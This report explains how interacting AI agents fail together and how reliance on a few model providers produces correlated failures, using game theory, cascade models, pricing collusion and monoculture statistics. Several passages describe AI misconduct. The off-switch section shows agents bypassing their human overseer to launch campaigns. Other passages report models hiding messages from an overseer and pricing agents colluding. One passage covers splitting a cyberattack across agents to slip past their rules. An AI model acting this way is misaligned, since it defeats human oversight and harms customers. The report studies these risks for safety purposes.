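# Failures from interacting AI agents and from dependence on a few AI providers

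## What the two risks are and how they connect

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal by taking actions and reacting to their results. Companies now use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers, and many of these agents run on models from a few suppliers. This creates two risks. Agents that behave acceptably when tested alone can fail once they start to affect one another. Organisations that rely on the same few models and suppliers can also fail at the same time, even if they have no dealings with each other.

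In an invented example of agents failing together, two bicycle makers each let an AI agent buy their aluminium tubing. Each company sensibly tells its agent to keep a month's stock and to order earlier when deliveries slow down. One agent places a large order, which lengthens their shared supplier's delivery times. The other agent then orders early, which lengthens them further, and the first agent orders early in response. After a week, each company has committed to buying three years' worth of tubing at twice the usual price. Both agents followed their instructions, and both had passed tests with a simulated supplier whose delivery times never changed.

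The other risk, dependence on a few AI providers, can cause failures even if agents never interact. In another invented example, twenty health insurers buy claims software from several vendors, all of which build on the same language model. A hospital group redesigns its discharge form and swaps the positions of two dates, so the model reads every hospital stay as ending before it began. All twenty insurers reject the group's claims on the same morning. Some had bought a second product to check the first, but it uses the same model and makes the same mistake.

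The tubing case has a real but harmless parallel. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon, each reacting to the other's price, raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the episode.

### What an agent is and where agents meet

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written by Gradient Institute researchers for the Australian government, describes the parts of an agent. The language model does the planning. A control program, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back to the model as text. Further software, called the scaffold, gives the model access to tools such as web search, files and memory. The harness runs these parts in a loop of planning, acting and observing. A model that answers one question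 and stops is not an agent by this definition, because it has no loop.

Two or more agents form a multi-agent system if one can affect what another does or knows, even if nobody designed them to work together. A message between them is enough, as is a calendar or codebase that both edit. The agents can also be instances of the same product. A company can start a hundred instances from one specification, and each has its own working context and counts as an agent.

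Agents can meet inside one organisation, which has authority over all of them. They can also meet across organisations under agreed rules, such as on a marketplace whose operator sets the terms, or on the open internet, where no one is in charge. Reid and colleagues organise their analysis by these three settings because a company's own controls reach less far in each successive one. A firm can easily misjudge which setting applies. For example, it may think its customer-service system is closed until a customer sends their own agent to make an enquiry.

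In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that few companies deliberately connect their agents. The main exception was coding tools that split a task among agents working in parallel. They caution that the market is changing fast and that they consulted only a selection of firms. If the finding is roughly right, unplanned encounters through shared documents or customers' own agents deserve at least as much attention as systems designed to connect agents.

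An emergent failure, such as the tubing purchases, is a harmful outcome that arises from interaction and that tests of each agent alone would not reveal. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) links the unstable forms of emergent behaviour to feedback. A system whose signals only reinforce one another escalates out of control, as a nuclear chain reaction does, but it can settle if some of the signals are dampening ones. The bicycle makers' agents had nothing to dampen their purchases, and a cap on total spending would have helped.

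Not all failures among agents are emergent in this strict sense. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) includes some multi-agent hazards that are entirely absent when agents operate alone, but many of the failures that Reid and colleagues describe begin as an ordinary mistake by one agent, which others then pass on or enlarge. Testing that agent alone might have caught the mistake, but it would not have shown how far the mistake could spread.

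### The layers under an AI product

*Unpacking the AI supply chain*, by Gambacorta and Shreeti, two economists at the Bank for International Settlements, divides the industry into five layers. The bottom layer is specialised chips, most of them from Nvidia. The second is the computing power that cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out. The third is training data, which is used to make the fourth, foundation models. These are large general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, on which other companies build. The top layer is applications, including chatbots, coding assistants and the insurers' claims software. In this report, "providers" are the companies that supply the foundation models or the cloud computing they run on.

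The actual supply chain is more complicated than a stack. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. They found, for example, that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, licenses OpenAI's models through Microsoft, and that IBM, which develops its own models, rents OpenAI's when a client's application needs a larger one. An IBM client could therefore depend on OpenAI without having a contract with it.

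Two products from different sellers may share a layer, and which layer they share affects which failures they have in common. Google and Apple announced in January that Apple's next foundation models, which will help power Siri, would build on Gemini (Google, 2026). Apple's AI features will continue to run on Apple's devices and private cloud. A fault in Gemini could therefore reappear in Siri, while an outage in Google's data centres might not affect Siri.

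Rival models can also depend on the same cloud. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that over 100,000 customers run Claude on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. That same month, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026), OpenAI revised its agreement with Microsoft and put its models on Amazon's cloud. A company that rents both Claude and OpenAI's models through Amazon can lose access to both in a single Amazon outage. However, the change also gave OpenAI's customers a choice of cloud that they had lacked.

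Concentration is the degree to which a few providers supply most of a market. A common measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, squares each company's share and adds up the squares. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the shares, then

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

and 1/HHI is the number of equally large companies that would produce the same score. For the links that concern models, Cen and colleagues found 1,204 companies but a 1/HHI of only about 28. That figure needs care. It counts reported relationships and not sales, and the search started from 36 large model providers, so those firms were bound to look central. On the other hand, Cen and colleagues think that shares of revenue would probably show more concentration.

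No single customer can do much about this. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which deals with British financial regulation, argues that each firm's choice of model may be reasonable, but no firm can see the dependence they all share from the inside or address it with its own controls.

Whether the result is a systemic risk depends on how much of a system it could disable. The term comes from finance, where it means the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market. Darius and colleagues extend it to events that seriously impair any system of people and technology, or a large part of one. The bicycle makers' losses don't meet that definition, but the rejected claims could if the twenty insurers cover most of the country's patients.

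### Three routes to joint failure

Failures are correlated when they coincide more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose two insurers each misread one form in a hundred. If their errors are independent, both will misread the same form about once in ten thousand. If both use one model, and it reads a given form the same way every time, both will misread the same form once in a hundred. Each insurer's own error rate is the same in both cases, so neither has reason to notice the difference.

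Concentration makes correlated failure more likely without guaranteeing it, and joint failures can come about in quite different ways:

- A cascade passes from one party to the next. An insurer's agent sends a wrong payment file to a bank's agent, which accepts it and freezes a hospital's account. The parties must be connected, but they need not share a supplier. Someone could in principle step in between one link and the next, although Reid and colleagues warn that agents act fast enough for a cascade to outrun the people overseeing it.
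- A shared service stops. A data centre fails, or a provider withdraws a model, and every customer loses it at once. People notice immediately. A contract with another provider helps, as long as that provider does not depend on the same cloud.
- A shared model errs everywhere at once. The service keeps running and the answers look normal, so the error can go on for a long time before anyone finds it. Another product helps only if its model would have made a different mistake.

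These routes can also combine. A stopped service can set off a cascade if all the provider's customers switch to a rival, which may then fail under the extra load.

The condition behind shared error is called monoculture, a term from farming, where relying on a single crop risks severe harm from a single shock. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use the term when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) extends it to systems that are merely built in similar ways, for example because they share training data or a foundation model. The wider sense is more useful for language models, because twenty insurers using five brands of model between them could still make some of the same mistakes if the five learned from overlapping data or from one another's output.

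### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Shared suppliers explain why separate organisations fail together. For failures among interacting agents, the broadest classification comes from a Cooperative AI Foundation report by Hammond and colleagues. It sorts failures by whether the agents have the same goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. To illustrate it, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on American rules for making way for an emergency vehicle (pull over to the right) and another on Indian rules (pull over to the left). The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. The result shows that agents with a shared goal can get in each other's way even when each follows a sound rule. It doesn't estimate how often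 this would happen in practice, because the researchers deliberately chose conflicting rules.

The report defines conflict as any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. War can fit this definition, and so can an AI assistant reserving a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. The tubing case also fits, because both companies would have been better off with smaller orders.

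Collusion is cooperation at someone else's expense. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017, and in a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues interpret this as strong evidence of collusion, but the evidence is indirect because the data are about prices and nobody observed an agreement. There may have been no agreement in the usual sense, since a program can learn from experience that undercutting its rival is unprofitable, without any communication between them.

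Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models improve, since better communication solves much of it. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which arise from the agents' goals and may get worse as agents become more skilled.

The paper also lists seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures: information that some agents have and others lack; network effects; selection pressures that favour bad behaviour; destabilising dynamics such as feedback loops; problems of commitment and trust; emergent agency, where a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has; and security weaknesses specific to groups of agents.

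### Where the two risks meet

Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so many interacting agents will be copies or close variants of the same model. Hammond and colleagues treat this similarity as a hazard, under the heading of network effects. A copy has the same faults as the other copies it interacts with.

If the two bicycle makers' agents run on the same model, both could mistake slow deliveries for a coming shortage at about the same time and for the same reason. If one company has another agent review large orders, and that agent also runs on the same model, it will probably find the reasoning convincing. Reid and colleagues list a shared base model among the conditions that let errors pass uncorrected from agent to agent and that lead groups of agents to a false consensus.

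Similarity also has advantages, so using different models is not an obvious remedy. In the driving experiment, the untrained copies did well and the two specialists did badly. Some decision theorists argue that an agent should cooperate with a near-copy of itself in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, because the copy will probably make the same choice. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Yet whatever helps copies cooperate may also help them collude. In one study that Hammond and colleagues describe, models were better at hiding messages from an overseer when they shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. A mixture of models could therefore make shared errors rarer and misunderstandings more common, and the size of each effect has to be measured.

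There are several kinds of evidence. Mathematical models show what follows from stated assumptions, which may not hold in practice. Experiments let researchers vary one thing at a time, in tasks the researchers chose. Researchers can also put the same questions to many AI models and measure how often the errors coincide, though mostly on questions with known answers. Incident reports and field studies cover real deployments, but only what someone noticed and was willing to publish. Outages and withdrawals show who depended on a service, but little about errors that leave the service running. Surveys and official monitoring cover whole sectors, as far as firms know their suppliers' suppliers. Remedies have also been tested, mostly under the same artificial conditions as the experiments.

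## Theory: how agents that behave well alone can fail together

A property composes if a system must have it whenever all of its parts do. Freedom from lead composes, because a wall of lead-free bricks contains no lead. But a hundred people can each talk quietly and still fill a room with noise, so quietness does not compose. Companies that test their AI agents one at a time are relying on safety to compose.

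Agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together even when none of them acts strategically. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can split it into steps that look harmless and give each step to a different agent. Every agent applies its rules correctly, and the attack goes ahead. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that many safety properties fail to compose. In the most carefully worked-out model of the problem, safety carries over from single agents to the group under one condition and can fail without it, so the claim in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) that "Alignment does not compose" is too sweeping.

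### Agents that accept correction

The model concerns corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people oversee it and switch it off. It builds on *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues, in which a single agent can act, ask a human first, or switch itself off. The agent estimates how much the action is worth to the human and knows the estimate may be wrong. A human who judges well will allow a good action and stop a bad one, so the agent loses nothing by asking and may avoid a mistake.

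If the human sometimes judges badly, asking has a cost. Suppose the agent's beliefs about the action's value form a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and let *β* measure how erratic the human is. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that the agent will ask only if

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/2*β*

An agent that is confident enough, or whose overseer is erratic enough, decides without asking the overseer. It goes ahead with the action, or switches itself off if it expects the action to do harm.

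They then add a second agent. They assume that one human oversees both agents, everyone receives the same payoff, and the agents choose at the same time without communicating. Each agent's beliefs are fixed and known to the other. The human knows the true value of every option but sometimes picks a worse one. An agent is individually corrigible if it would ask when the other agent is switched off.

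In the example, each agent controls one advertising campaign and can bypass the marketing manager to launch it. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with *σ* and *β* both equal to 1. The table shows the profit each agent expects from each pair of choices, with agent 1's listed first.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps |
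|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 asks** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 asks, because 0.49 is better than 0.48. If agent 2 launches, agent 1 does better to launch too, because asking would let the manager run only agent 2's campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 2 is in the same position, and both launching is the only pair of choices that neither agent would want to change alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. (The calculation leaves out agents that choose at random.) Yet both agents expect a better result if both ask. A promise to ask would have to be binding, because agent 1 gains slightly by launching when agent 2 asks.

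In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine a case where talking might be enough. Two countries' AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each country gets 6 if both systems ask their governments before acting and 3 if both act at once, while a country whose system asks when the other acts gets 2. Both asking is stable, but so is both acting, because a system that expects the other to act will act too.

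Corrigibility does carry over if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any number of agents. But a small departure from the sum can break it. An agent with *μ* = 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5 that applies when *σ* and *β* are 1. If two campaigns earn an extra 0.15 by running together, this agent's contribution alongside an active partner is worth 0.55, and the agent stops asking. They report the same kind of failure for several other ways of combining the values, and they consider it the norm.

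How serious this problem is depends on how often the overseer errs. With *β* = 1, a manager who knows that a campaign is worth 0.48 approves it only 62% of the time. A manager who never erred would remove the problem, because asking never rules out what the agent would have done by itself. The proof therefore applies to agents that have reason to doubt their overseer's judgement. It also assumes that agents calculate expected value perfectly, so it does not show how often real agents would behave this way.

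### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can also harm their customers when each one's agent does just what its owner wants. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, sets out the standard model. In it, *n* sellers offer the same product at the same cost and compete in every period. As long as they all charge a high price, they equally share a total profit of *π* per period. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes all of *π* for one period, after which everyone sells at cost and earns nothing more.

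Let *δ* be what a pound of profit next period is worth to a seller today. Keeping the high price is worth

(*π*/*n*)(1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …) = *π*/(*n*(1 − *δ*))

and undercutting is worth *π*. The high price can therefore last if

*δ* ≥ (*n* − 1)/*n*

The threshold rises from 0.5 with two sellers to 0.875 with eight, because each of the eight gives up seven-eighths of the immediate profit by not undercutting and receives only an eighth of the profit in later periods.

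This works without an agreement because each seller can tell from its rivals' past prices that they would retaliate against a price cut, so the high price is its most profitable choice. Testing one agent against competitors whose prices never change would not reveal this, because those competitors don't retaliate when undercut.

Fast repricing makes the condition easier to meet, because retaliation comes sooner and a seller that undercuts has less time to profit. If a seller values money a year from now at about 10% less than money today, and prices change daily, then *δ* is about 0.9997. In the model, more than 3,000 sellers could then sustain a high price. That number is unrealistic, but it suggests that a low *δ* will rarely prevent pricing software from sustaining high prices unless its owner gives it a short horizon. An agent designed to maximize only today's profit has a *δ* of zero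 and will undercut.

Other obstacles matter more. If a newcomer enters and sells at cost with probability *m* each period, the threshold for two sellers rises to 1/(2 − *m*), which is 0.67 when *m* is one half. Hidden prices are also an obstacle, because a seller that loses customers cannot tell whether a rival has undercut it or demand has fallen. Selling at cost is also a stable outcome. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that theory does not predict which stable outcome a market will reach, so experiments are needed to find out whether AI agents settle on the high price.

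### When a fault spreads and when it dies out

The simplest model of a cascade comes from the study of epidemics. Suppose each faulty agent sends its output to *k* others, and each recipient adopts the fault with probability *p*. One faulty agent then produces *kp* new ones on average, which produce (*kp*)² more, and so on. The fault tends to die out if *kp* is below 1 and can keep spreading if *kp* is above 1.

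With *k* = 6 and *p* = 0.1, *kp* is 0.6, and a fault reaches 2.5 agents on average, counting the one where it began. If agents accept bad inputs three times as easily, so that *p* is 0.3, *kp* rises to 1.8, and the model predicts about 19 newly faulty agents in the fifth round and 357 in the tenth. Even then, about a fifth of faults die out by chance, usually in the first round or two, so a few harmless incidents are weak evidence that a system is below the threshold.

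The approximation assumes that every message reaches an agent that isn't yet faulty, which stops being true as the fault spreads. By the fourth round, the second calculation predicts more than 20 faulty agents in a team of 20. Overlapping contacts slow the spread even earlier, because agents that work closely together send much of their output to one another.

Repeated exposure can have the opposite effect. If an agent hears the same false claim from three other agents, and each has an independent 10% chance of convincing it, the chance that it accepts the claim is 27%. The chance may be higher if the agent treats their agreement as confirmation, or lower if whatever made it reject the claim the first time also makes it reject the repeats.

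Copies of one model fit the assumptions even less well. An average *p* of 0.3 could mean that each recipient has its own 30% chance of accepting any fault, or that 30% of faults convince every copy and the rest convince none. *kp* is 1.8 in both cases, but the second case would produce fewer cascades, and those would reach every copy. Measurements of *p* therefore need to include how much it varies from fault to fault, as well as its average.

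### Feedback and the flash crash of 2010

A cascade can run in one direction only, whereas feedback comes back to the agent that started it, as with the two bicycle makers. A well-documented case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. It involved conventional trading programs and no language models. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied it in *The Flash Crash*, using transaction records for every account in the market for E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index.

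At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule makes sense if heavy trading means many willing buyers. But high-speed traders had begun to pass the same contracts back and forth. According to the regulators' report, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these traders traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

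A simplified calculation shows how the selling rule could lead the program to sell more and more. Suppose each contract it sells changes hands *h* times within a minute, counting the first sale. This adds *h* to the volume, and the program responds by selling 0.09*h* more contracts. Its sales keep growing if 0.09*h* is above 1, which requires each contract to change hands more than about 11 times. This condition has the same form as *kp* > 1.

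By 2:45:28, buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices then stabilised and began to recover. The disruption had already spread to other markets, where over 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-speed traders did not change how they traded as prices fell. They and slower traders of the same type never held more than about 6,000 contracts combined, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. Analysts disagree about how much the selling program was to blame. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program never placed the kind of order that executes immediately, but another study found that half of its orders were of that kind.

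The five-second pause was possible because all E-mini trading takes place on one exchange. Language-model agents usually act more slowly than trading programs, which leaves more time to intervene, but the open internet has no central place to pause them all.

### The "emergent systemic risk horizon"

Each of these models covers one mechanism. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, propose something more general, which they call the emergent systemic risk horizon. It is a boundary beyond which a group of interacting models becomes unstable even though every model in it remains aligned. They expect its position to depend on three dimensions, and suggest ways to measure each:

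- Interaction topology is the pattern of who communicates with and influences whom. One could time how long an error takes to reach half the agents, or count the share that adopt a risky behaviour.
- Cognitive opacity is the degree to which people cannot follow the agents' reasoning and messages. The proposed measure is the fraction of outputs whose rationale nobody can reconstruct from the logs.
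- Objective divergence is how far the agents' goals drift apart. The measure here compares the original objectives with the group's behaviour after long interaction.

Researchers could measure these things, but they cannot yet use the horizon to predict the results. Bisconti and colleagues write that the most serious failures occur when all three dimensions reach certain thresholds, but they do not give the thresholds or a formula for combining the dimensions. Even the direction of an effect can be unclear. They write that dense connections spread errors quickly, but that sparse ones make it harder for the group to correct errors. The categories also need work. The definition covers only risks that tests of a single model cannot reveal, but the list of risks includes sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), which such tests can detect.

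Bisconti and colleagues call the framework conceptual and preliminary, and leave its validation to later experiments. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same group, restates the horizon and then considers ways to govern agents.

A test would have to hold the agents fixed and change only how they interact. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does this in 15 simulated scenarios, keeping the agents' roles, prompts and objectives the same while varying such things as who talks to whom or what the incentives are. Harm is measured in a way chosen beforehand. This design can show that interaction causes a failure. Evidence for a horizon would also require harm to jump at a point predicted in advance, because if harm rose smoothly with the number of connections, there would be no boundary. The cascade model is far narrower, but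 it does make this kind of prediction.

### Are these just design faults?

A sceptic could reply that most of these cases are ordinary engineering mistakes that a test of the whole system would have caught, and that calling them "emergent" makes them sound grander than they are. The fund's selling program should have had a price limit. The advertising firm should not have given its agents the power to overrule the manager. A team that suffers cascades can cut the number of connections from six to three, which at *p* = 0.3 brings *kp* down to 0.9.

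The sceptic's objection has considerable merit. Pierucci and colleagues accept it for miscoordination, which they think common standards and better error handling can reduce. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) also gives it some support. The experiment held the agents' objectives, task and prompt format constant and changed only the rule for what happened to them when things went wrong. Among agents running on Gemini 3 Pro, changing who bore the loss shifted the group's behaviour by 60 percentage points relative to a cooperative benchmark. Designers can choose such rules, but several of the patterns reversed in other groups of agents, so a designer cannot tell whether a rule is safe without testing it on the agents it will apply to.

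The sceptic's argument is weakest for collusion and conflict, which both Pierucci and colleagues and Hammond and colleagues trace to the agents' goals. In the pricing game, no seller has a bug to fix, and a seller that reprogrammed its agent to charge less would lose money.

Calling a failure a design fault also assumes that someone designed the whole system. A single company can test all its agents together and remove powers they should not have. When agents from two companies interact, each company has designed only its own side. Sometimes a safeguard on one side is enough, as either bicycle maker could have limited its losses with a spending cap. But neither could have tested the two agents together without access to the other's agent and its instructions.

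## Theory: what shared models do to the odds of simultaneous failure

Suppose ten organisations that never interact each use an AI service that has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. The expected number of failures across the ten is 0.1 a day, or about 37 a year, whether each organisation has its own provider or all ten share one.

The two cases differ in how failures are spread across the year. With ten independent providers, at least one organisation has a failure on about 35 days a year, and it is usually alone. Three or more fail on the same day about once in 24 years. The chance that all ten fail on a given day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which means once every 10²⁰ days on average, or about 20 million times the age of the universe. With a single provider whose failure takes down every customer, failures occur on only three or four days a year, but all ten organisations fail on each of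 them, so the chance of a total failure is 1% a day.

### Correlation and the effective number

Most real cases lie between these two. Let *n* be the number of organisations, *p* the chance that each one fails, and *r* the average correlation between pairs of them. If *r* is 0, failures in different organisations coincide no more often than by chance, and if *r* is 1, they always coincide. If one organisation has failed, the chance that another has failed too is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*), which is close to *r* when failures are rare. With *p* at 1% and *r* at 0.3, it is about 31%.

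The expected number of failures is *np*, whatever the value of *r*. The variance, which measures how widely the daily number swings around that average, is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Each organisation adds *p*(1 − *p*) to this total, and each pair adds 2*rp*(1 − *p*). For the ten organisations, the variance rises from 0.099 when *r* is 0 to 0.99 when *r* is 1.

The square brackets hold the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. Dividing *n* by that factor gives the effective number, which is how many independent models would produce an average with the same variance:

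*n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

The formula comes from survey statistics. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a language model that answers the same question many times and takes a majority vote. Ten models are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones when their correlation *r* is 0.1, to 2.7 when it is 0.3 and to 1.8 when it is 0.5. Adding more models soon helps very little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.3, a hundred models are equivalent to 3.26 independent ones and a million to 3.33. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured correlation of 0.70 among ten agents running on one model, so they are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

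The effective number is a good guide to how far one can trust an average or a vote. It is a poor guide to the odds of total failure. In each of the following arrangements, every organisation fails on 1% of days, the average correlation is 1/9 and the effective number is exactly 5:

- The ten organisations form five pairs, and each pair has its own independent provider. All ten fail on the same day about once in 27 million years.
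- Some days are harder than others for everyone, perhaps because of unusual inputs, but on any given day each organisation still fails or succeeds by its own luck. Under the beta-binomial model, which Yu and colleagues use for repeated answers, all ten fail about once in 5,300 years.
- Each organisation has its own independent faults, and all ten also rely on one component that occasionally takes everyone down. All ten fail about once in two and a half years.

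These cases can have the same average correlation, so estimating the odds of a total failure requires looking for the common component or counting how often everyone failed at once.

Adding more organisations does not dilute a common component either. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers, prove this for a large group of agents. Each agent has its own independent losses, which average *L*, and a common shock costs every agent *M* with probability *s*. Consider the average loss per agent on the worst days, where *t* is the fraction of days that count as worst. If *s* is no larger than *t*, this loss approaches

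*Ms*/*t* + *L*

as the number of agents grows. The agents' own losses average out, but the shock does not. If it costs £100 and strikes on 1% of days, the worst 1% of days cost £100 + *L* per agent, however many agents there are.

The choice of *t* matters. Suppose half the agents move to a second model, whose shocks are as frequent as the first model's but independent of them. The loss on the worst 1% of days falls to about £50 + *L*. On the worst 5% of days it stays at £20 + *L*, because those days include all the shocks whether there is one model or two. A regulator who looked only at the 5% figure would see no benefit from the second model.

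### When concentration is still worth it

A shared provider may well fail less often than ten small ones. It can spread the cost of good engineering over more customers, and *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that a provider's fix for a defect benefits every insurer that adopts the corrected model. Suppose the shared provider fails on 0.2% of days, compared with 1% for each small provider. The better choice for the ten organisations then depends on whether harm grows faster than the number of simultaneous failures.

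Simultaneous failure probably doesn't matter for ten accountancy firms that use AI to sort invoices. If each firm loses £10,000 on a day without the service, outages cost the ten firms £365,000 a year with separate providers and £73,000 with the shared one, which fails a fifth as often. They should share, even though every failure will hit all of them, because only the failure rate matters when harm is proportional to the number of failures.

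Sharing a provider can even be better when that provider is no more reliable than the alternatives. If a product passes through ten companies in turn and any one of them can stop production, ten simultaneous failures do no more harm than one. If every provider fails on 1% of days, production stops on about 35 days a year when the companies use separate providers that fail independently, but on only three or four when they all share one.

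Now suppose the ten organisations are a large city's emergency departments, and they use AI to decide which patients to treat first. If one or two departments have to close, ambulances can take patients to the others, but if three or more close at once, people die. With separate providers, that many closures coincide about once in 24 years. With a shared provider, this happens once in 500 days, even though each department fails only a fifth as often. Sharing is safer only if the shared provider fails on fewer than about 0.011% of days, which would make it nearly 90 times as reliable as each separate provider.

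Insurers are in a similar position to the hospitals. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer but cannot easily price the losses when an AI provider's failure hits many customers at once.

These comparisons also assume a fixed failure rate, but the rate may change if someone is trying to cause a failure. An attacker who finds a flaw in a shared model can use it against all ten organisations. Nagaraj and Lee show that if the attacker's reward grows with the number of users and the cost of the attack does not, the risk rises as more users join. A provider's good record from when it had few customers could therefore understate the risk once it has many.

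### How a more accurate ranking can lead to worse hires

Sharing a model can also make decisions worse on ordinary days, when nothing has broken. Kleinberg and Raghavan show this for hiring.

A small invented case has the same structure. Two firms each want to hire one of three applicants. One applicant, Ada, is worth 100 to whichever firm hires her and the other two are worth nothing, but the firms don't know which applicant is the valuable one. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. A recruiter ranks Ada first 50% of the time, second 25% and last 25%. The algorithm is more accurate, ranking her first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first, and each firm hires the highest applicant on its list who is still available. The table shows each firm's expected gain, with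 firm 1 listed first.

| | Firm 2 uses its recruiter | Firm 2 uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses its recruiter** | 40.6, 40.6 | 37.5, 47.5 |
| **Firm 1 uses the algorithm** | 47.5, 37.5 | 40, 40 |

Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. Both therefore adopt it, and each expects to gain 40, less than the 40.6 each would have expected if both had kept their recruiters.

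Separate rankings give Ada a second chance. If the first firm overlooks her, the second firm's recruiter may still spot her, and the chance that both firms miss her is 18.75%. If both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, so both miss her whenever the algorithm ranks her last, which happens 20% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two posts to fill. Under their conditions, the committee does better to make one hire and draw up a new ranking the next day for the second than to hire the runner-up from the old ranking.

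They prove that, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total, provided two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on that list. Second, a firm choosing second must do better if its rival used a less accurate ranking. Both conditions are plausible, but either can fail. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using its rival's ranking than by using an independent one of equal accuracy.

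The losses in their examples are small. In one, the hires are worth about 4% less than they would have been with recruiters. In another, with three firms, each firm's expected gain falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The effect disappears if the algorithm is good enough. If it put Ada first 65% of the time and last only 15%, each firm would expect 42.5 and both would be right to use it.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that when firms choose freely among sources of advice, their hires are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible combination of choices. The result holds for any number of firms, but it assumes that no candidate has negative value and that every ranking is more likely to place a better candidate above a worse one than below. They find the result reassuring, though it still allows a loss of up to half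 the possible value and doesn't cover an algorithm that systematically ranks good candidates below bad ones. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that total value can improve drastically when firms consider their rivals' likely choices instead of simply following the ranking.

### When every system fails the same person

So far the losses have fallen on the organisations. An applicant cares about something else, which is whether a rejection from one employer means a rejection from all of them. *Picking on the Same Person* calls this outcome homogenisation and measures it with a ratio. If *k* systems have failure rates *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

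*H* = (share of people whom all *k* systems fail) / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ)

The denominator of *H* is the share of people expected to fail everywhere if the systems were independent. Suppose three employers each reject half of their applicants. If their decisions are independent, 12.5% of applicants get three rejections. If all three use the same algorithm in the same way, 50% do, so *H* is 50/12.5, or 4. *H* would be 1 if the decisions were independent, and 0 if nobody failed everywhere.

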